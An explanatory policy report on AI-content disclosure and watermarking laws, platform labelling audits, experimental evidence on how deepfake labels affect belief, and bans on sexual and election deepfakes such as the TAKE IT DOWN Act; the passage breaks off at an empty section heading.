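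California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free checking tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, will also require large platforms to look for standard provenance data, show it to users, and avoid knowingly removing it.

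The laws differ mainly in what they require of platforms. China and India require platforms to act on what they find, and California soon will. The EU imposes duties on providers and professional deployers but does not specifically require platforms to read markings or show labels.

### How much platforms label

Rijsbosch and colleagues have carried out the most detailed audit of what the largest platforms do. In late August 2026 they collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, using 15 search terms related to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "trump", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake".

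Three of the researchers then examined 500 randomly selected posts, 400 of them from the risk searches. They applied the Commission's definition of a deepfake from the viewpoint of someone with little digital experience, and judged 75 posts to be deepfakes. Of the 43 deepfakes from the risk searches, only 14 (33%) carried an AI label from the platform's labelling system. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. They included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians.

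The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count seems to include labels that creators added with the platform's own tool. The share that platforms labelled without the creator's help may therefore be lower than 33%. With only 43 deepfakes in the sample, the true rate could also plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 47%, even if they were selected at random. On individual platforms, between 20% and 50% of the AI-generated posts and deepfakes from risk searches carried a label, but these figures rest on so few posts that they are weak evidence of which platform does better.

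The researchers also could not be certain which posts were deepfakes. Pairs of them agreed 84% of the time before discussing their differences. They counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs that it was, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts in which they had found no clear signs carried an AI label.

Posts from the AI-related searches had labels much more often. Creators who write "madewithai" in a caption may be more willing to use the label, or less likely to remove the markings. The result suggests that labels are most common on posts whose captions already mention AI, where viewers need them least.

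In their second test, the researchers avoided the problem of recognising fakes by making their own. They generated 17 images and videos with ten popular tools and posted them from a new account, making 59 uploads in all. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals, while the other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Excluding the Luma files, they had labelled 34 of 52, or 65%.

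| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts from risk searches with an AI label | Posts from AI searches with an AI label | AI labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 33% | 82% |

The third and fourth columns cover all the collected posts, whether or not AI made them. X's 1% could therefore mean that X labels little of its AI content or that it showed the researchers little of it. Only the second column measures how well a platform recognises content known to be synthetic.

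Some of the failures are hard to excuse. Both OpenAI files carried valid C2PA metadata, which TikTok and YouTube say they read, but TikTok labelled neither file and YouTube did not label the video. Other failures seem to come from incompatible formats. Files from the Chinese generator Kling had a metadata field named "AIGC", apparently the hidden label that Chinese law requires, but the standard C2PA checking tool could not verify them. The four platforms labelled only one of seven Kling uploads.

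The platforms also removed signals that others could have used. The posts the researchers downloaded had lost most of their original metadata, though the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools read had generally survived. Only TikTok consistently added a machine-readable record of its own label to the downloaded files. A labelled video saved from another platform and reposted elsewhere may therefore carry fewer signals than the original. The code's commitment to keep markings does not solve this, because it covers files that an AI system transforms, not files that a platform merely hosts.

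Instagram requires creators to label realistic video and audio but not still images. On X, labelling is optional. Only one of the 43 deepfakes from the risk searches had an AI keyword in the creator's caption.

Neither test measures compliance with the AI Act. Most of the generators were probably still in their grace period, many of the posts predated August, and private individuals had no duty to label. The upload test used one account on one day. The audit also missed deepfakes that platforms had already taken down, and there may be many of them. In Instagram's reports to the EU's moderation database, 99.97% of the decisions on content tagged as synthetic media were removals or demotions. Sekwenz found that platforms took 98% of all such decisions on their own initiative, so very few came from user reports.

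### Is labelling improving?

Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise earlier audits, which found less labelling and relied more on creators. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics looked at top search results for common hashtags and found labels on about half of the AI-generated posts on TikTok and under a quarter of those on Instagram. In August it studied TikTok accounts that used AI agents to produce posts. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and mentioned AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%. A 2025 master's thesis by Kuipers found platform labels on 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos with AI hashtags.

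The upload tests offer a closer comparison. Earlier in 2026 the publication *Indicator* posted content from Google, Meta and OpenAI generators. YouTube labelled roughly half of it, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 14%. In the September test, YouTube labelled 63%, TikTok 59% and Instagram 82%. Instagram's rise is too large for chance to explain easily, but the September test used more generators, so some of the change may come from the choice of files.

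Platforms have clearly become better at reading markings, but this doesn't mean they have become much better at finding deepfakes whose makers removed the markings. For that they would need the detectors discussed in the previous section. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Because the system makes errors, creators can remove the labels it applies, though not labels based on more reliable signals. This option protects honest creators from false alarms, but it also lets dishonest ones remove correct labels.

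### Who has reason to comply

The argument for disclosure assumes, first, that those who make deepfakes comply. There is fairly good evidence that large commercial generators do. Nine of the ten tools in the audit embedded machine-readable signals, even though most of the companies had not signed the code and many could still have relied on the grace period. These companies are easy to identify, have revenue to lose, and can add marking to a tool once and have it apply to every user.

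Professional deployers are also identifiable, but they have a reason to hesitate to label their content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts attracted less engagement. An advertiser or influencer who discloses may therefore be at a disadvantage unless competitors have to disclose too, which is a good argument for making the duty compulsory.

Disclosure duties are harder to apply to open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model and anyone can run or modify it. The AI Act applies to complete systems released under free licences, but the Commission's guidelines exclude components such as a bare model and only encourage their developers to build in markings. If separate software adds the watermark, a user can delete that software. A watermark trained into the model is harder to remove, but the user can retrain the model or redraw its output with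 another one. During the drafting of the code, WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, named open-weight models as one of four areas where the text needed strengthening. Stricter rules would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Someone who intends to deceive can choose an unmarked tool, strip the metadata, or attack the watermark, but often they don't need to. A scammer who plays a cloned voice over the phone can use a tool that marks its output, because the victim's phone does not check for marks. Nor does marking undo the harm from a sexual deepfake, and the Commission says that a label does not affect whether an image is illegal. At most, investigators might learn from a surviving mark which company's tool produced the image. They would not learn from it who used the tool, because the guidelines say that providers should not process information about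 the creator for this purpose.

### Does marking lawful content still help?

Disclosure rules can be useful even if they bind only people who mean no harm, because lawful content can also mislead. A satirist may post a fake speech that followers recognise as a joke, and a stranger may then repost it as news. If the marking is still there, the second platform can label the clip without anyone's cooperation. The same is true of realistic disaster scenes whose makers only wanted views. This benefit depends on platforms preserving and reading markings, so binding duties on platforms would probably increase it more than further signatures on the code would.

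Marking also leaves investigators fewer items to examine by other means, because when a watermark detector with a low false-positive rate finds a watermark, they can quickly conclude that AI had some part in making the image.

The absence of a marking is much less informative. Suppose that 90% of all AI images carry a marking, but only 10% of those made to deceive do, and authentic photographs never do. A deceptive fake then has a 90% chance of being unmarked, and an authentic photograph a 100% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, so a missing marking should hardly change anyone's mind about whether an image is authentic. Marking every lawful AI image would not change this ratio. Viewers may nevertheless take a missing label as a sign of authenticity.

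Marking can therefore reduce accidental deception about elections and other public events, but it offers little protection against a private individual who sets out to deceive voters.

### The dispute over marked text

In August 2026 the marking duty started a dispute about honest users. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August support machine-readable marking. The text they write carries a hidden watermark. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic to add text watermarks to future Claude models*, reported that Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it cannot yet reliably limit it by region. Users cannot switch it off, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

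In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Mike Masnick worried about people who use AI reasonably, for instance to review and edit their own writing, though he had no sympathy for those who feared they could no longer cheat. He argued that a watermark shows only whether AI was involved, not how it was used, and that people hostile to AI can use it to accuse others of cheating. He also argued that the fear behind the law, that deepfakes would fool the public, had been largely overhyped, and that Europe had burdened honest writers to deal with a threat that never really materialised.

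Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark may appear in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Yet the Commission's guidelines list grammar correction and translation among the uses that need no marking. The watermark can therefore expose people whom the law meant to leave alone. The code's free checking tools will increase this risk by letting anyone test a colleague's or student's work.

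Mitchell reports that the system estimates how likely it is that Claude was used and does not establish authorship. That is accurate, but an accuser may treat the estimate as proof. The law also does not treat the watermark as a public admission. Text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a journalist who uses Claude as Masnick does would have nothing to disclose.

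A stronger reply is that a watermark test with a strict threshold, like the one in the earlier example, would wrongly implicate very few people who did not use AI at all. Teachers and employers already accuse people based on style or on software that guesses. The test moves the risk from people who never used AI to people who used it lightly.

More detailed markings could help the second group. The code encourages signatories to record more about where content came from, and the common icons can distinguish generated from modified work. Detailed records suit images, whose files can carry them, but work badly for text, which loses its metadata and keeps only the watermark when pasted into another document.

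Masnick's claim that deepfakes are overhyped is weaker. It is about public deception and does not address sexual deepfakes. Even on public deception, Rijsbosch and colleagues found unlabelled deepfakes with large audiences, although view counts do not show that anyone believed them. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake excludes text, so the dispute over Claude's watermark is no reason to stop marking images and video.

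His concern about crude yes-or-no answers does apply to images. If a photographer sharpens a genuine picture of a politician with an AI tool that marks everything it edits, a check will show that AI was involved. The politician then has an excuse to dismiss the picture as fake, as he would after a detector's false alarm.

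## What labels do to the people who see them

Platforms had labelled about a third of the deepfakes in the audit's risk searches, but a label protects people only if they discount the labelled content. For example, if a labelled video seems to show an official admitting to taking a bribe, viewers have to notice the label, accept that the video is synthetic, conclude that it is no evidence of a bribe, and then judge the official without being influenced by the video.

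Studies often measure one of these four outcomes and treat it as the whole effect. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler argue that researchers tend to ask how credible a fake seems and overlook the false beliefs and changed attitudes it causes. The results for labels are strongest on whether people believe a picture and weakest on whether it influences them.

### Noticing the label and accepting it

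People often fail to register where a picture came from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some participants also saw a photo credit or an AI label. Afterwards, participants as a whole were poor at recalling the picture's origin.

Other participants have remembered labels well. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* found that people shown labelled real and fake videos of President Biden correctly attributed 94% of the fake statements to a deepfake and 84% of the genuine ones to a real video. But people watching a few videos for an experiment probably pay more attention than people scrolling through a feed.

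In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and generated faces. Labels drew attention early, and people looked at labelled faces in more but shorter glances. Their brain responses were the same for real and generated faces, so they had little besides the label to distinguish them and no good way to tell if it was wrong.

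People who notice a warning do not always accept it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments. The first two, with 175 and 275 participants in the United States, used a face-swapped video of a fictional local official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. The third, with 223 participants in the UK, used a generated video of a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat. Among participants who read a warning that the specific video they were about to see was a deepfake, and then watched it, 69%, 82% and 60% in the three experiments agreed that it was fake.

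Fewer than half of the people who agreed mentioned the warning as a reason. Most pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. The warning may have prompted them to look for defects. If so, it will work less well as generators improve and leave fewer of them.

### Belief in what the picture shows

Labels modestly reduce belief in false pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each, with or without a label. Each post contained a misleading AI image that had circulated online. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim. On average, labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

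A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, a label that lowers belief by 0.25 standard deviations moves a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 40th percentile. Many people who see the label therefore still believe the claim more than many who do not see it.

Results from Germany are similar. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, six with AI images and six with genuine news photographs, and asked whether each event had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images carried a label. An "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.09 on a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic).

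The effect looks smaller when participants only have to decide whether a claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts each to 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Participants rejected false claims illustrated with AI images 82.1% of the time without a label and 84.9% with one. They had little room to improve because the instructions told them to look for false claims and most were already suspicious.

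### Influence that survives the warning

Clark and Lewandowsky also asked participants whether the person in the video was guilty and why they thought so. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video's content as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Warning that this video was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake, first experiment | Not tested | 53% |
| Official, deepfake, second experiment | 86% | 47% |
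| Official, real recording, second experiment | 90% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake, third experiment | 88% | 56% |
| Influencer, real recording, third experiment | 83% | 79% |

The warning helped, but about half the people who received it still relied on the deepfake. In the first two experiments, a control group saw a version with noise covering the incriminating words, and only 10% to 12% of them judged the official guilty based on the video. Among warned participants who said the deepfake was fake, 54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments still used its content to find the person guilty.

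These people may have been reasoning sensibly. When participants were asked whether the video was fake, their average answer was often closer to "maybe yes" than to "definitely yes", and someone who is unsure about a video can reasonably suspect the person in it. The story was also fictional, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out that participants treated the confession as part of the plot. Some groups were also small. In the second experiment, only 34 people both received the specific warning and saw the deepfake.

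*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, addresses some of these objections. It reports two experiments with 1,250 UK participants each. Everyone read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver, while a control group saw no video. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned participants still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

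In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the damaging introduction removed only about half of the effect the deepfake had with a respected witness and no warning. One explanation is that people dislike gaps in a story, so without another suspect they keep using the accusation even though they have reason to reject it.

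This warning's wording, "likely to be false", left some room for suspicion. But it stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, so a small notice on a social media post would probably have less effect.

Fuller corrections may work better than labels. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) reports that homemade deepfakes created false memories of invented political scandals and in some cases reduced reported voting intention by up to 20%, though they were not consistently more effective than text. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after debriefing. But a debriefing comes from the people who made the fake, so viewers have no reason to doubt it, and a platform can rarely offer a correction that is as convincing.

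Labels have even less effect on persuasion by argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

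*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar difference between whether people believe content and whether it influences them. The study used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of this research. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a note saying ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but support for it did not change significantly.

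These two results are only weak evidence against labelling deepfakes. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reader can sensibly ignore the label. But a video of a confession should persuade viewers only if the confession happened. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are therefore more troubling, and they concern the kind of content that the AI Act requires deployers to label.

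### When only some fakes carry a label

Viewers who learn to expect labels on fakes may trust unlabeled pictures more, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checking, where Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people more willing to believe headlines without warnings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their experiment to look for the effect in images. Participants who had seen labels rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth the size of a label's direct effect. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The increase for AI images was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to establish whether the effect differed between the two kinds of image.

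If a feed contains 300 deepfakes and 300 genuine pictures, any given picture has a 50% chance of being fake. If the platform then labels 100 of the deepfakes, 200 of the 500 unlabelled pictures are fake, or 40%. Viewers are therefore right to trust an unlabelled picture a little more, but they shouldn't assume it has been verified, because two-thirds of the deepfakes have no label.

The German estimates give a rough idea of the net effect. A label lowers a deepfake's rating by 0.091, and an unlabelled picture gains 0.019. The average change for the 300 deepfakes is:

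(100 × −0.091 + 200 × 0.019) ÷ 300 = −0.018

If the platform labelled every deepfake, the change would be −0.091, so labelling a third of them gives about a fifth of the full benefit. With the smaller estimate for AI images, 0.011, the average change is −0.023, or a quarter of the full benefit. Labels would make deepfakes more believable on average only if coverage fell below about 17% on the larger estimate or 11% on the smaller one. The calculation assumes that the effects are the same at every level of coverage, although participants in the experiment saw labels on half the fakes.

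The average also doesn't show that people who set out to deceive benefit most from the extra trust, because they are the most likely to avoid labels. In an election, a small rise in the credibility of a few malicious videos could matter more than a larger fall in the credibility of many harmless ones.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a different spillover when they paired true and false claims with AI images and ordinary photographs. Participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs. An AI label cannot expose this familiar trick of giving an old or unrelated photograph a misleading caption, because the photograph is real. The labels seem to have led people to take the absence of a label as a sign of truth.

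The evidence is mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover in an experiment with news headlines. Wang and colleagues found no change in general concern about online misinformation, though they did not ask participants to rate other items. Spearing and colleagues found a spillover in the opposite direction, as participants who had read the deepfake warning also considered the narrator's introduction less reliable. A warning can thus make people distrust material near the fake, while a system of labels may increase their trust in separate posts without labels.

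The implied authenticity effect is therefore plausible and probably small, but researchers have not established it for unlabelled deepfakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues used only twelve images, and other images might give a different result. They point to one possible remedy from research on headlines, where adding "verified" labels to checked items removed the extra trust in unlabelled ones.

### "AI-generated" or "misleading"?

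A label can describe how someone made a picture or warn that it may mislead. The AI Act requires only the first kind. In the first experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, the label "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "manipulated" by 0.27 and "false" by 0.23. The difference from "AI-generated" was statistically significant for "manipulated" but not for "false".

Their second experiment varied separately whether a label said that AI had generated the image and whether it said that the image could mislead people. Each message reduced belief by itself, and a label with both lowered it by 0.34 standard deviations. There was no sign that either message made the other more effective.

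A label's wording matters more for sharing. Labels as a group made people slightly less willing to share a post, by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. But labeling an image only as AI-generated tended to have little effect on whether people intended to share, like or comment. People share posts that are funny or support their side, and learning how an image was made does not remove those reasons.

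In Germany, the two kinds of label worked about equally well. "AI-generated" reduced perceived authenticity by 0.27 standard deviations and "misleading" by 0.28. However, the small print under "misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so the result shows only that adding a warning to that statement made almost no difference.

A warning about harm can be applied to deceptive pictures without also labelling accurate illustrations. But somebody must first decide that the content is misleading, which takes time and is open to dispute during an election. A company that knows a picture's origin can add an "AI-generated" label automatically. However, this label also covers much accurate content, and viewers often read it as a warning even though it states only the picture's origin.

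### The cost to accurate content and honest campaigns

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. Together with the greater belief in false claims illustrated with real photographs, this outweighed the benefit of labels on false AI posts. The researchers measured how well participants separated true from false claims with a statistic called *d′*:

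*d′* = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and a *d′* of 0 means a person cannot tell true from false. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given a set of claims that is half true and half false, someone with no leaning towards either answer would judge about 59% correctly without labels and 58% with them. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but a policy meant to help people recognise false claims should produce a gain.

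The result depends on the mix of posts. In the experiment, a quarter of the posts paired a true claim with a realistic AI image. This combination was so uncommon on fact-checking sites that the researchers had to write new captions to create it. Labels would do more good and less harm on a platform where most realistic AI images accompany false claims.

Labels also reduce trust in text. Altay and Gilardi found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when they were true, because they assumed that AI had written the whole article. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people that tested labels on science posts on social media. According to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), the label made true posts less credible and false ones more credible. The increase for false posts contradicts the results for images, so it may be specific to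 science or to text. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports that participants with strongly negative views of AI marked down accurate posts even more, but that their suspicion only partly protected them against false ones.

Some of this distrust may fade as people become familiar with AI. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before they read the article. The explanation reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy by 0.16 points, about as much as the average effect. If people do get used to AI, labels will do less damage to trust in accurate content, but they may also become weaker warnings against deepfakes.

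Disclosing the use of AI can also make people trust the discloser less. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Political campaigns face the same problem. Researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested disclaimers based on state laws in advertisements for fictional candidates. Viewers thought less of the candidate who ran an advertisement with a disclaimer, including when the advertisement attacked an opponent.

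That penalty is useful if the advertisement contains a deceptive fake, because it gives campaigns a reason not to make one. But it may also hurt a campaign that uses AI to generate a harmless background, while an anonymous account that ignores the law escapes it. Limiting the disclosure rule to deceptive portrayals of real people would make harmless uses less likely to be penalized. Only enforcement against those who fail to disclose can deal with accounts that ignore the law.

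### The liar's dividend

The same doubts can help a politician escape blame for something real. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video he had posted conceding the election was a deepfake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then read invented responses. In some, the politician said that nobody can know what is true any more. In others, the politician blamed opponents for spreading a false story and asked supporters to rally round. Both responses raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did.

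The tactic worked against written reports of a scandal but largely failed against video. That is reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing video generators were widely available, and people may now find it easier to believe that a video is fake. Players in the repeated listening game described earlier became worse at recognising genuine speech, which supports this possibility.

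An incorrect label would strengthen the politician's denial. In the second experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, some participants read a warning that a real recording of the official was a deepfake. Of these participants, 66% held him guilty because of the recording, compared with 90% of those who saw it without a warning. In the third experiment, the false warning made much less difference, and the fall in guilt ratings was not statistically significant.

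General warnings also carry a risk. A notice reminding people that deepfakes exist lowered their average belief in the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, although it did not make them more likely to call the real recording fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such notices. A public campaign that tells voters to beware of deepfakes, without identifying any, could help a guilty politician in the same way.

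Accurate labels on fakes might reduce the liar's dividend. In the German experiment, they slightly increased trust in genuine photographs, so the implied authenticity effect is partly a benefit. A politician would also find it harder to dismiss a genuine recording as fake if platforms reliably labelled fakes and had not labelled that one. But platforms currently label so few fakes that a missing label is weak evidence that a recording is genuine.

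Provenance records offer a better answer to claims that a real recording is fake, because they can support the recording directly. YouTube shows a "captured with a camera" notice when a video's C2PA metadata confirms it, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. A journalist with the original file and an intact record could use the record to answer a denial. However, many important recordings come from old phones, leaked copies or messaging apps and will have no record. As provenance records become common, a politician may point to a missing one as evidence of forgery. Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a provenance record restores belief after a denial, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

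### Labels on sexual deepfakes

A label on a sexual deepfake can correct one false belief, that the person shown posed for the picture or took part in the act. This may matter to a victim whose employer or family has seen it. But if about half the people who accept that a confession is fake still hold it against the speaker, some viewers may also think differently of a person after seeing a sexual image they know is fake. The confession experiments were about guilt, however, and reactions to sexual images may be stronger or weaker.

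A label would probably do little to stop a fake nude from spreading. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labeling misleading pictures "AI-generated" hardly changed people's willingness to share them. Someone who made the picture with a nudification tool already knows it is fake, and those who pass it on to humiliate the person shown do not need it to be real.

Better proof of authenticity could hurt some victims. When a former partner publishes a genuine intimate photograph, the person in it may be able to limit the damage by saying that it is a deepfake. A provenance record showing that a camera took the picture would disprove that claim, just as it would disprove a politician's false claim that real footage is fake.

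## Bans on sexual deepfakes, election deepfakes and the tools that make them

Labeling a fake nude does not stop it from circulating, so lawmakers have mainly used bans to protect the people shown in sexual deepfakes. Laws can punish whoever makes or shares the image, require platforms to remove it after a complaint, or forbid companies from supplying the tools used to make it. These approaches differ in what must be proved and whom they fail to cover.

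| What the law forbids | Example | What someone must prove | Who may escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the image | UK offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult | The accused made it without consent or a reasonable belief in consent | Makers whom nobody suspects |
| Sharing it | Publishing offence in the TAKE IT DOWN Act | The accused knowingly published it without consent and, for an adult, meant or caused harm | Anonymous publishers, and people who keep the image private |
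| Leaving it online after a complaint | Removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act | The platform received a valid request and did not act within 48 hours | Sites that ignore US regulators |
| Supplying the tool | Minnesota's nudification ban | The service let a user create a realistic fake nude of an identifiable person | People who run the software on their own computers |

### Makers and sharers

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created two offences for England and Wales: making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, and asking someone else to make one. Both apply even if the image is never shared. Sharing one was already an offence under the Online Safety Act 2023. South Korea went further in 2024. It dropped a requirement that the maker intend to distribute the image, and made it a crime to possess, buy or view one.

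A Minnesota case shows why it matters whether a law covers making sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them. In February 2026 three women told a legislative committee that a man they knew had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of other women. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes their testimony. Jessica Guistolise had trusted the man for more than 20 years, and he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt. If the maker never publishes the images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offence does not apply, even if he has been identified. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would make it a crime to nudify an image of another person.

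Such offences are hard to enforce because the images are kept private, which is also why the offences are needed. Police will seldom learn of an image unless somebody happens to see it on the maker's device.

Election bans usually target sharing, because an election deepfake does its damage when voters see it. As The Volokh Conspiracy described in February 2026, Minnesota makes it an offence to knowingly share such a deepfake within a 90-day window without the consent of the person depicted. Once a video has been reshared, it becomes difficult to prove that a person sharing it knew it was fake. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted an AI-generated video of Vice President Kamala Harris, labelled as parody. Elon Musk shared it without mentioning that it was a parody, and a Minnesota legislator named Franson then shared Musk's post. Although Kohls had labelled the video, anyone who shared it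 later could say they thought it was an obvious joke, or that they thought it was real.

South Korea's Public Official Election Act avoids some of these problems by banning realistic AI-generated campaign material from 90 days before polling day, even if it is labelled. Prosecutors do not have to show that a clip would harm a candidate's prospects, a test that a federal court found too vague in California's AB 2839. The ban also stops a campaign from using a harmless AI-generated likeness of its own candidate.

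Denmark is considering a ban that would go beyond sexual and election deepfakes. A bill introduced in October 2026 would protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes in general, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Satire, parody and political or social criticism would remain lawful unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered others. That limit could cause problems, because somebody would have to judge how dangerous a piece of satire is.

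### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

The Act's criminal offence has applied since May 2025. To convict someone of publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult, a federal prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused knowingly published the image through an online service;
2. it is a digital forgery of an identifiable person, as defined in the first section;
3. that person did not consent to the publication;
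4. the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
5. the image is not a matter of public concern;
6. the accused intended to cause harm, or did cause it.

The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is a minor, the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort is a separate offence.

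The removal duty is much easier to trigger. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, a valid request must contain a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual, and contact details. An authorised representative can sign for the victim. Once it receives a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

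Orrick points out that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. A platform could also argue that a cropped or mirrored copy is not "identical", because it is a different file and looks slightly different, and that the victim must therefore report it separately. Orrick sensibly advises companies to use matching tools that also recognise altered copies, but the wording of the duty doesn't require this.

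The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. A platform that breaks it may face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC (2026). The duty covers social media, messaging services, and image and video sharing sites.

Notice and removal depends on the victim finding the image. Mallory Jones described in material submitted to the Minnesota legislature how a man had turned her Instagram photos into sexual deepfakes and posted them with her name on several pornography sites. She did not find out for more than seven months, so a 48-hour removal deadline would have started only after the fakes had gained hundreds of thousands of views each.

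### Enforcement so far

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May 2026 it began enforcing the law and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no procedure for receiving them.

The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. In its announcement, the agency said the companies appeared to be violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act by not giving victims a way to request the removal of images on their services. It did not allege that offering the tools was itself illegal, because the Act does not ban them. A nudification site could therefore respond by adding a removal form and honouring requests, while continuing to sell fake nudes. Users who published the images would still risk prosecution.

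The FTC was still gathering complaints in September, when it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). There has been no sign of a penalty against a platform under the Act, but investigations often take longer than six months, so it is too early to tell whether the agency will impose one.

Prosecutors have brought a few criminal cases. Orrick reports that federal prosecutors in Brooklyn announced the arrest of two people for violating the Act. Other prosecutions rely on older laws against child sexual abuse material, which apply whether or not anyone publishes the images. The U.S. Justice Department prosecuted a Minnesota school employee who had photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the pictures into abuse images.

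### Will platforms remove too much?

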